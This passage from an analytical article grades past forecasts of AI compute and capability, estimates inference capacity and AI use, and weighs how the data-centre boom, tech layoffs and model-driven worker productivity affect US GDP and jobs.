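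By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated how fast capability would improve that year. Computing power mostly kept pace with the scenario's forecasts, and OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. But the scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%.

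The AI Futures Project concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The median across individual predictions was higher, at 84%, because seven of the fifteen concerned compute. The project weighted whole categories instead, so that the compute forecasts wouldn't dominate the result. A second grading in mid-2026 put the overall pace at 70–90%.

### Which errors were most common

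| Forecast | Spending | Compute per dollar | What compute would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Far too high | No figure | No figure |
| Carey, 2018 | Upper limit, not reached | About right | Brain comparisons only |
| Cotra, 2020 | Close for 2025, too low since | About right | Far too low |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Right that the old pace would end | About right | No figure |
| Lohn, 2023 | Too low | No figure | Too low once methods changed |
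| Davidson, 2023 | Close | Close | Far too low |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Roughly on track | Roughly on track | A minimum, already exceeded in mathematics |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Mostly on pace | Mostly on pace | Too high for 2025 |

The most common serious error was misjudging what the compute would achieve. Cotra, Davidson and Lohn all underestimated the gains from better methods, while AI 2027 overestimated short-term progress. Because the errors went in both directions, always shifting the date earlier wouldn't fix them. Using a wide range for algorithmic progress would help more. Cotra used a single central path, and her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

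Errors in forecasting spending came second, and they tended to happen when growth changed pace. OpenAI projected that a boom would continue just as it was ending, and Lohn projected that a lull would continue just before the next boom.

### Would extending the capability trend have worked better?

A fair test of these forecasts compares them with a simple extension of past capability trends. On SWE-bench, even a forecast of no change would have missed by only 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 for AI 2027.

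Over longer periods, forecasts based on time horizons and those based on computing power have errors closer in size. METR's time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate it would grow 35-fold in three years, compared with about 330-fold at the faster pace measured since 2023. A forecaster who relied on the slower rate would have ended up about 14 months behind after three years. One who expected effective compute to grow 2.5- to 3.6-fold a year, instead of 10.7-fold, would have fallen 17–22 months behind over the same period.

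Simple extrapolation looks slightly better here, but the comparison is unfair to Cotra. METR published the 7-month trend in 2025, using data up to that year, and Cotra had no comparable series to extend in 2020. A trend in task length also doesn't give a date for AGI unless someone decides how long a task AGI must complete.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had sped up relative to a straight-line trend starting in 2023. The best fit across the three used separate lines for reasoning models and older ones, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Neither extending the old capability line nor counting training compute would have predicted this acceleration, and the 2025 time-horizon projection, which extended the old line, missed it.

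Reasoning from compute has been more useful for finding limits. Lohn and Musser could tell from the projected cost that the 3.4-month doubling of compute had to stop, which they could not have learned from test scores.

### Why this record may mislead

These eight forecasts are famous, which makes them a poor sample of all forecasts based on compute. People remember predictions that were bold, influential or strikingly right, and nobody has collected the rest. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a complete record of its own predictions because it makes about ten each year and grades all of them the next. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. These predictions cover many subjects and look only a year ahead, so their success rate can't be applied to long-range compute forecasts.

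The eight forecasts are also less independent than they look. Davidson built on Cotra's framework, Lohn worked on both CSET reports, and those reports and Carey's all started from OpenAI's trend. Epoch AI made one of the forecasts and supplied much of the data for judging the others, and the AI Futures Project assessed its own work.

Most of the later forecasts cover a single boom in which spending, compute and capability all rose quickly, so almost any forecast of rapid growth would have looked accurate on at least one of the three. The closest thing to a test of slower growth is the lull after 2018, which affected only the largest training runs. None of these forecasts has yet been tested against several years of falling investment.

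## From computing power to actual use

A trained model affects output and jobs only when people use it, and running it takes inference compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had enough inference chips to do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so OpenAI could use that much serving customers in two days. Doubling the size of a lab's next training run need not increase the number of customers it serves, and a lab that trains nothing new for a year can still have a much larger economic effect if more people use its existing models.

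Four quantities connect chips to work that someone pays for:

*paid tasks = chips available for inference × tokens per chip ÷ tokens per task × share of capacity that customers pay for*

The number of chips a lab has available for inference depends on how many it keeps for research and training. OpenAI kept about half of its chips for these uses in 2025. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses a shift from inference back toward training. Such a shift would leave less compute for customers even if the lab's total kept growing.

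### Why capacity grew faster than compute

According to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026), the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, such as finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Capacity to run agents grew by a further factor of 1.8 because of a shift toward chips that run them better than the chips' arithmetic speed suggests.

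To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far. When the conversation is long, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. Agents have long conversations because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. SemiAnalysis adds that the stored results can outgrow a chip's fast memory and must then move quickly between machines. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed and leave out these memory limits. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent.

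*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, and models how much of a fixed workload each type of chip could serve relative to Nvidia's GB300. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for running agents. A stock of 2.5 million H100-equivalents could therefore be 2.5 million H100s or a million GB300s, and the GB300s could run ten times as many agents. Part of this difference in capacity comes from the connections between chips. GB300s linked in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s linked in groups of eight, although both use the same generation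 of silicon.

The index estimates what hardware could do, but real capacity also depends on how long users will wait. An operator who promises fast answers has much less capacity to sell, because each system must handle fewer requests at once. In tests by the benchmarking group MLCommons, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens a second when it handled 1,536 requests at once, but each user got only 32. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second and total output fell to about 800.

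Software and storage can also raise capacity without any new AI chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested one eight-chip machine on real coding sessions. Adding shared storage for earlier results gave 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour, because the machine had to redo less work. Both companies benefit from such findings.

The gap between capacity and compute should narrow as GB300s and similar chips make up most of the stock, unless the next generation brings another large gain. Nvidia expects such a gain from its next generation, Vera Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's own tests, Vera Rubin served up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. That is a vendor's best case, and the average gain will probably be smaller.

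### How much work could the chips do?

A rough estimate for the five leading labs at the end of 2025 needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the labs use | 6.1 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's central estimates |
| Share used for inference | 50% | OpenAI's split in 2025, applied to all five |
| Tokens per H100-equivalent per day | 40 million | Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for OpenAI: 19 trillion tokens from 480,000 H100-equivalents |
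| Tokens to do an hour of human work | 300,000 | Near the middle of GPT-5's range on METR's software tasks |
| Human working day | 8 hours | Convention |

The labs would have about 3 million H100-equivalents for inference, which would produce about 120 trillion tokens a day. This total is plausible because Google's models alone reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025. At 300,000 tokens per hour of human work, 120 trillion tokens equal 400 million hours of work a day, or 50 million people working eight hours each.

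GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. Changing only that assumption gives:

| Tokens per hour of human work | Hours of work per day | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2 billion | 150 million |
| 300,000 | 400 million | 50 million |
| 1 million | 120 million | 15 million |

A tenfold rise in tokens per task would cancel about 18 months of capacity growth at the 4.6-fold pace. Such a rise could easily happen. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

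All of these figures hold only if the models can do the work and somebody wants it done. They also leave out the time people spend checking the results. They are a maximum for suitable tasks and don't measure the number of jobs. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the token counts may be wrong for a lawyer's or a nurse's work.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate of 50 million for five labs is about seven times as high, mainly because it covers more than six times as many chips. It also uses Epoch AI's figure for tokens per chip, so the two estimates aren't independent.

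Most of Epoch AI's wide range comes from uncertainty about how much human work a token is worth. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day. If each of GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as one of those, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of 80 million workers. The estimate based on the METR tasks is 2.4–24 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI partly inferred the 19 trillion tokens from the number of ChatGPT messages, which measures use rather than capacity, so OpenAI's chips may have been able to produce more.

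Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead estimate capacity from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027, because it limits how many AI chips anyone can make. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers took over 90% of this memory, by value, in 2025. Li and Bye calculate how many chips the memory allows, then use tests of how many agents each chip can serve to get the total. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports their result as 33–171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Because agents can run day and night, they would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees.

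These are hours of running time, whereas the 2025 estimate tried to measure work done. An agent may finish a day's programming in an hour or waste the hour on a wrong approach, so comparing 7 million with 140–700 million does not give a growth rate. The number of agents also depends on the model. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many.

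### What people actually use

Token counts come closest to measuring the load on the chips, but they measure useful work poorly. A token in a throwaway summary counts the same as one in a working program, and totals rise when models generate more reasoning tokens for the same question. Companies also publish token counts selectively. Message counts can understate the work done, because one message can now start hours of agent work. ChatGPT's daily messages rose 5.8-fold in the year to June 2025, to 2.6 billion.

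Revenue is better evidence that people value the work, because they paid for it. According to a company filing, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, but annualised figures multiply a short period, so one good month can inflate them. Li and Bye estimate that revenue at the leading developers has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the developers' combined annualised revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Revenue growth is also partly a cause of the buildout, because it encourages further spending on chips.

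Revenue excludes free use and labs' use of their own models. For example, Epoch AI found that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

Converting revenue into a quantity of work requires a price, and estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses posted prices for more than 3,000 models and finds that prices adjusted for quality fell by about half each year over 2025–26. Without the adjustment, the price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. If that holds for most customers, growth in revenue is a fair guide to growth in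 paid tasks. The 13-fold figure would be the wrong one to use because it measures what customers could save by staying at last year's level of performance, and many buy better models instead.

Surveys can measure how widely AI has spread, including among people who don't pay for it. In a 2026 poll of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Sampling error alone is about 2.4 percentage points either way. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. The number of frequent users is a poor measure of demand for chips, because one person running agents can use more compute than many people who chat.

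Disclosures in research papers show a similar pattern among mathematicians. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Authors may have become more willing to disclose it, but actual use probably rose quickly too. The world's stock of chips grew far less than sixfold in those four months, so better models or changing habits must explain most of the rise.

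### Why surveys disagree

Surveys of workers and surveys of firms can both be accurate and still give very different rates of AI use. Suppose an economy has ten firms. The largest has 910 employees and uses AI, and the other nine have ten employees each and don't. Only 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. If a fifth of the large firm's staff use it daily, about 18% of all workers are daily users.

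The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a very large sample and covers the previous two weeks, so it is good for tracking change over time. But its headline figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Its original question covered only AI used in producing goods or services, so a manager whose staff used it to write emails could honestly answer no. Managers also may not know what their staff use. Workers know more about their own AI use, but they may hide it from an employer or not notice it in ordinary software.

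Neither type of survey measures intensity of use well. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI of workers in jobs that AI could largely automate, such as bookkeeping. These workers used AI for about three times as many suitable tasks as less exposed workers did, but still for far fewer than it could do in theory. Alex Martin-Richmond, an economist at OpenAI, told IT Brief UK that many people were still working out how to take full advantage of the tools. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has reason to stress how much more people could do with them. If the finding is right, though, use could grow a lot without any improvement in the models, provided there are enough chips.

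### A shortage of chips or a shortage of demand?

New chips increase use only if customers are waiting for them. Three signs help to tell whether they are, and each can mislead:

| Sign | Shortage of chips | Weak demand | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Labs limit customers who pay by the token | Labs raise limits and offer discounts | Limits on flat-fee subscriptions may only prevent losses |
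| Rental prices | Rise, even for old chips | Fall, especially for old chips | Expensive memory can raise prices by making new chips cost more |
| Idle capacity | Little, outside quiet hours | Many working machines without customers | Chips waiting for electricity also sit idle |

The rental price of an old chip is probably the most useful of the three. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so a rising price suggests that customers will rent any chip they can get. The share of serving capacity used for paid traffic, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* calls billable utilization, would be the best measure of idle capacity, but outsiders rarely see it.

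Most evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of computing power. Rental prices had risen about 30% by May, and in the third quarter Anthropic paid well above long-term rates to get compute quickly. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In June, Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) reported scarce chips, surging memory prices and limited power. Apollo is an asset manager with investments to sell, but the rise in rental prices supports its account.

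Forecasts of memory supply are weaker evidence. According to TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, analysts expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory to meet about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. That demand comes from companies building AI hardware, and those companies may be overestimating how much their customers will want.

New chips are a better predictor of AI use when demand already exceeds supply. Suppose customers want 150 units of work a day and existing chips can supply only 100. If 30% more capacity comes online, use rises by 30% almost at once, and a forecaster can predict the increase from delivery and installation dates. If customers want only 80 units, the same new chips add no use at first. Use then grows only when prices fall or people find more for AI to do, so past adoption is a better guide than hardware.

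A shortage can also end quickly when supply is growing this fast. Suppose users want 150 units of capacity, 100 are available, and capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. The shortage would end in about six months if demand only doubled each year. The shortage would continue if demand grew fivefold a year, the same rate as the leading developers' revenue. Rising token use per task would prolong it, because each chip would complete fewer tasks.

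Li and Bye estimate that if 20% of the planned computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year, several times the $1 trillion in revenue that fivefold growth would produce by the end of 2027. Lower prices could close some of the gap, labs could use more of the chips for research, or some chips could sit idle. A forecaster looking two years ahead therefore shouldn't assume that use will keep rising in step with capacity just because it does during a shortage.

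## What the building boom does to output and jobs by itself

Building data centres raises GDP and employment even if they later go unused, so a forecaster has to subtract this effect before attributing any gains to AI. Published estimates of the effect range from "basically zero" to 92% of US growth, mostly because they treat imports differently.

### A $100 billion purchase

GDP adds up spending on what a country produces:

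*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

If American companies spend $100 billion on data centres, investment rises by the full $100 billion, including what they spent on imported servers. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so only the part of the purchase produced in the United States adds to GDP.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that companies import about 90% of their computers and 80% of their communication equipment, but only 10% of construction. Imports then make up 75% of total spending on the three, so $100 billion of this spending adds $75 billion to imports and $25 billion to GDP.

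The domestic part could be somewhat larger. If computing equipment takes two-thirds of the money, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, and the United States imports 90% of that equipment and 10% of everything else, $37 billion would be left for GDP. This is probably a little high, because some of the power and cooling equipment in the remaining third also comes from abroad. CCIA, a technology trade group, cites estimates that equipment takes 78% of data-centre spending and that the United States imports 70–90% of it, which would leave $28–43 billion.

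Only a change in spending affects growth. If the companies spend another $100 billion the next year, GDP stays $25 billion higher than it would otherwise have been, but it doesn't grow any further as a result. If they cut spending to $50 billion, GDP falls by $12.5 billion, however useful the existing data centres are.

Official statistics may miss some of the US income from the boom. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but other companies make them and assemble many of the servers abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by economists at the Bank of Italy, notes that the national accounts can understate US output if they don't fully record the designers' profits as exports. Goldman Sachs tried to correct for such gaps using company revenues, and put AI's true contribution since 2022 at $160 billion, compared with $45 billion in measured GDP, according to Fortune (2025).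 A forecaster predicting official GDP should still subtract the smaller figure, because official GDP doesn't include the rest.

Running a data centre also adds to GDP, sometimes before anyone benefits from the AI. When a lab rents computing power to train a model, the national accounts can record the cost as research and development, which counts as investment even if the model fails. A chatbot subscription counts directly if a consumer buys it, but if a carmaker buys it, it is a cost of making cars and counts only as part of the cars' value.

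*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a rack of Nvidia servers costing about $4.5 million to install could earn $6.6–10.1 million a year in rent. On that basis, AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment does. But the estimate assumes that the servers are fully used and rented at posted prices, and large customers usually negotiate their own prices.

### From 92% of growth to almost nothing

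Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He did not subtract imports. He added that the economy would probably have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors.

S&P Global reached a similar figure, 80%, by measuring growth in private domestic demand, which excludes trade. Using company accounts can lead to the same mistake. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, calculates that one year's increase in capex at the five largest cloud companies equalled about one percentage point of the 6% growth in US GDP, before adjusting for inflation. But much of that money went to imports, and some paid for data centres in other countries.

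*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* reports that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but just under 0.3 points afterwards. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the three quarters, it averaged a little under 0.4 points, or about 15% of average growth of 2.5%, though the paper gives the share as around 20%.

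A share of GDP growth is a poor measure of what the building boom adds to output. A contribution of 0.4 percentage points is 16% of growth when the economy grows 2.5%, but 80% when it grows 0.5%. GDP shrank in the first quarter of 2025, so a share of growth for that quarter is meaningless.

The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues works in percentage points instead. Leaving out a small correction for compounding, it calculates

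*contribution to growth ≈ category's share of GDP × category's annualised real growth*

A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows at a 40% annual rate adds 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. Soto and colleagues add up the contributions from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then add the contribution from net exports of computers and parts, which is usually negative. Because some imported computers go to households, the researchers multiply the trade figures by capital goods' share of trade in capital and consumer goods.

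The contribution of AI-related spending to GDP growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), it was 0.75 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025 before imports were subtracted and 0.14 after. In the next quarter, it was 0.73 points after imports were subtracted. Someone could pick a quarter to support a claim of either a boom or no effect, so it is better to average over a year.

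| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, 2025 | First half of 2025 | All information-processing equipment and software | Left in | 92% of growth |
| S&P Global | First half of 2025 | Data centres and high-tech spending | Left in | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | First three quarters of 2025 | All technology investment | Subtracted | 0.2–0.6 points of growth |
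| Soto and colleagues | Late 2025 and early 2026 | Software, computers, data centres and power | Subtracted for computers | 0.14 and 0.73 points of growth |
| Furman, 2026 | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Data-centre spending above its earlier trend | Subtracted | 0.3% of GDP in total |

Furman's newer estimate is the most useful for a forecaster because it compares the economy with how large it would have been without the boom. He counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Imports account for about one percentage point of that. He then runs the remaining domestic spending through FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In the model, people who earn money from the boom spend some of it, but the Fed raises interest rates, which holds back other investment. The two effects seem to nearly cancel, since GDP ends up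 higher by about the amount of the domestic spending.

A gain of 0.3% over a little more than two years is only about 0.13 percentage points of growth a year. Goldman's figure for measured GDP works out to about 0.1 points a year since 2022, so Furman's estimate is compatible with the Goldman chief economist's description of the 2025 effect as "basically zero" (quoted in Futurism). The Bank of Italy and Federal Reserve figures are larger partly because they include software and computers that companies would have bought anyway.

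### The stock market and the forecast

Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the building has, because people tend to spend more when their shares go up. Furman finds that the building and the rise in share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6%. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT.

Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute roughly checks the size of this effect in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* by assuming that people cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of stock-market wealth they lose. A $10 trillion loss would then reduce consumer spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. That is roughly twice the stock-market effect in Furman's simulation, but Bivens considers a large fall in the whole market, which would also erase gains unrelated to AI.

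Suppose US output grows half a percentage point faster in a year than a forecaster expected. Furman's 0.6% is about a quarter of a point a year, so the building boom and share prices could explain about half of the extra growth even if AI had not yet made anyone more productive.

These effects can reverse. Furman's simulation implies that if the building boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. A forecaster could easily mistake that slowdown for evidence that AI had stopped working. If spending instead stayed at 1.6% of GDP above trend, the level expected by the end of 2026, the gain from building would level off at about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028.

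### What other sectors lose

Other investment has been weak during the boom. In the last quarter of 2025, US business investment in computer and communication equipment rose 61%, while investment in other equipment fell 17%, apparently at annualised rates. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, who called the decline "worryingly broad-based". Allen estimated that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025, which is close to the other import-adjusted estimates of the direct gain.

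Furman finds a similar pattern over a longer period. Private investment excluding computers, communication equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, spending on factory construction fell 22% in a year, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell 13%.

These declines could mean that AI is crowding out other investment, by raising interest rates or competing for the same workers and materials. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, reports economist Neil Dutta's warning that the rush to build data centres could make it harder to build houses. But AI may not have caused the declines. Companies might be building fewer offices because more people work from home, for instance. If AI did cause much of the decline, simple import-adjusted figures overstate the boom's net effect. Furman's simulation allows for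 higher interest rates, but not necessarily for local shortages of electricians.

Prices give more direct evidence of competition for resources. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that prices for memory chips and software have risen enough to raise headline inflation. Software prices may have risen partly because the products now include AI features, but makers of phones and ordinary computers have to compete with data centres for memory.

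Electricity could become a larger problem. The buildout Van Nieuwerburgh projects would need at least as much electricity as all American homes now use. If supply doesn't keep up, factories and households will pay more for power, which leaves them less to spend on other things.

### Jobs during and after construction

About $25 billion of the $100 billion purchase is produced in the US. At roughly $200,000 of output per worker a year, that corresponds to about 125,000 people working for a year. Ignoring imports would give 500,000. Much of the other work is done in places such as Taiwan. The Progressive Policy Institute links a forecast of 9.6% growth there in a single year to the data-centre boom.

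Even 125,000 is probably too high an estimate of the additional jobs, because some of these workers would otherwise have been building something else. Employers can also meet extra demand with longer hours. In Furman's simulation, the building boom raises GDP by 0.3% but lowers the unemployment rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. That is roughly 170,000 fewer unemployed people in a labour force of about 170 million, after more than two years of building.

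This difference also raises measured productivity. If output rises 0.3% and employment about 0.1%, output per worker rises about 0.2%, even if nobody has used AI.

Most of the jobs last only as long as construction continues. Electricians, pipefitters and concrete crews move on once a site is finished, and a small staff of technicians, guards and maintenance workers can run it. Construction employment depends on how much companies are currently building, so building the same number of data centres each year doesn't add construction jobs. A fall in construction employment could mean that building has slowed, and is weak evidence of whether AI is replacing workers.

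### Layoffs that help to pay for chips

Some technology companies have cut staff while spending more on hardware, and Meta's explanation for its cuts has changed. In January 2025 it planned to cut about 5% of its staff for poor performance and hire replacements that year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to cut roughly 5% of staff, targeting lowest performers* (2025). In April 2026 it announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. In an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Meta said it was making the cuts to run the company more efficiently and to offset "the other investments we're making".

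Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more explicit at a staff meeting that Paul covered for Reuters. He said the company had two major costs, computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. He also denied that efficiency gains from AI tools were driving the layoffs. Zuckerberg had reason to say this to employees who were already angry about the company's AI plans. But Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, also told investors that a smaller workforce would help offset the investments, even though claiming large efficiency gains from AI might have impressed them more.

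The layoffs could pay for only a small part of the hardware. Bank of America estimated that they would save $7–8 billion a year, according to HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce*. That is 5–6% of the $125–145 billion in capital spending that Meta (2026) expected for the year. Meta had just raised that range by $10 billion, more than the annual saving, mainly because of higher component prices. Meta also held $81 billion in cash and marketable securities, so it could have kept the staff and accepted lower profits. The cuts were therefore a choice about profit margins as well as a way to raise money.

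Oracle had less cash to spare. In the financial year ending in May 2025, its capital spending of $21.2 billion exceeded the $20.8 billion in cash that its operations brought in, Fortune (2026) reports. TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* describes the layoffs that followed. Oracle's accounts fit the explanation that it cut jobs to help pay for its capital spending, but the evidence is weaker than for Meta, whose executives gave that reason themselves.

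Such cuts make spending and job losses rise together without any automation. Suppose one company buys $40 billion of chips and lays off 8,000 people to protect its profits, while another changes neither its spending nor its staff. Comparing the two would link higher AI spending to fewer jobs, even if AI had taken over none of the work. If many of the people laid off were programmers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, the result would look even more like automation. Construction jobs create the opposite error, because employment at building contractors rises with the same spending.

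The distortion is larger for technology companies than for the whole economy. TechRepublic cites a count of more than 119,800 layoffs at 196 technology companies. Even if all those layoffs were in the United States and the savings paid for chips, they would amount to less than 0.1% of the US labour force.

Job cuts are better evidence of automation at companies that use AI but rent their computing power, since these companies have no data centres to pay for. Cuts that finance hardware should come around the time a company commits to buying it, while cuts from automation can come only after the chips are running and people have changed how they work. Output also helps distinguish the two, because a company that has automated a task can maintain its output with fewer people, while one that is only saving money may have to delay or drop projects.

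## From use to productivity, and how long it takes

Apart from the building boom, any effect on productivity, or output per hour worked, has to come from people using AI. Better models make individual workers faster, but much of that gain doesn't reach a firm's finished output, and national statistics show little sign of it so far.

### Better models make workers faster

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They did the first text unaided, as a test of skill. Merali then randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 language models or to a control group without one. Otherwise, the most capable translators might have chosen the best models, making their own speed look like an effect of the model.

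Access to a model cut the average time per text from 10 minutes to about 7. Among translators with a model, each tenfold increase in the compute used to train it cut the time by 12.3% and also improved grades. A second regression in the paper, which uses percentage changes instead of seconds, gives a reduction of about 9%. The half of translators who were slower on the first text saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

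Merali (2025), a follow-up also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. It again randomly assigned each person one of 13 models or none. People with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute, which mostly reflects speed because pay per acceptable task was fixed. Each extra year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. If release dates made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

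Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. A tenfold increase in compute went with a 6% cut in task time, and the models' training compute grew about sixfold a year, which together account for a little over half of the 8%. The evidence for this split is much weaker than the evidence for the 8% itself. If compute had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate this large about 31% of the time. Merali randomised who used each model, but not how much compute went into each one. Larger models tend to be newer and to use better methods, so the estimated effect of compute probably includes some algorithmic progress. The 12.3% estimate for translators probably does too.

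Taken at face value, the split implies that spending has a modest effect on workers' speed. If training compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the yearly time saving would fall from about 8% to about 6%.

It is also unclear how closely the study followed its plan. A public registration that Merali filed in May 2025, apparently for the same experiment, describes 250 people in five professions and 16 models. The paper reports twice as many people, three professions and 13 models, and cites a different registration. Such changes are common, but they make the result less convincing because it only just passes the usual 5% significance threshold.

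### Tasks that need other software

The gains were smaller on what Merali calls agentic tasks, which involve several steps in other programs, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. A year of model progress cut the time for these tasks by 4.8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 10.7% for analysis and writing.

But participants could use the models only through a chat window, with little access to tools. The model could explain how to build the chart, but the person had to build it. Agents can now operate the software themselves, so we can't infer much from this result about how much time agents would save.

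The results on quality may hold for longer. When Merali graded the models' answers without human editing, each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, improving weak drafts but making strong ones worse. If this happens in ordinary offices, a better model will save time without improving the finished work, at least until people learn when to leave its answers unedited.

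### From 8% a year to 20% for the country

Merali turns these results into a national forecast with a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size:

*national gain = share of tasks AI can help with × labour's share of their cost × average saving on those tasks*

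The first two numbers are 19.9% and 57%. For the third, Merali starts with the experiment's 81% gain and assumes task times fall 8% a year for five years, the midpoint of a decade. Workers would then produce 1.81 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as much per hour as without AI, a gain of 175%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 20%.

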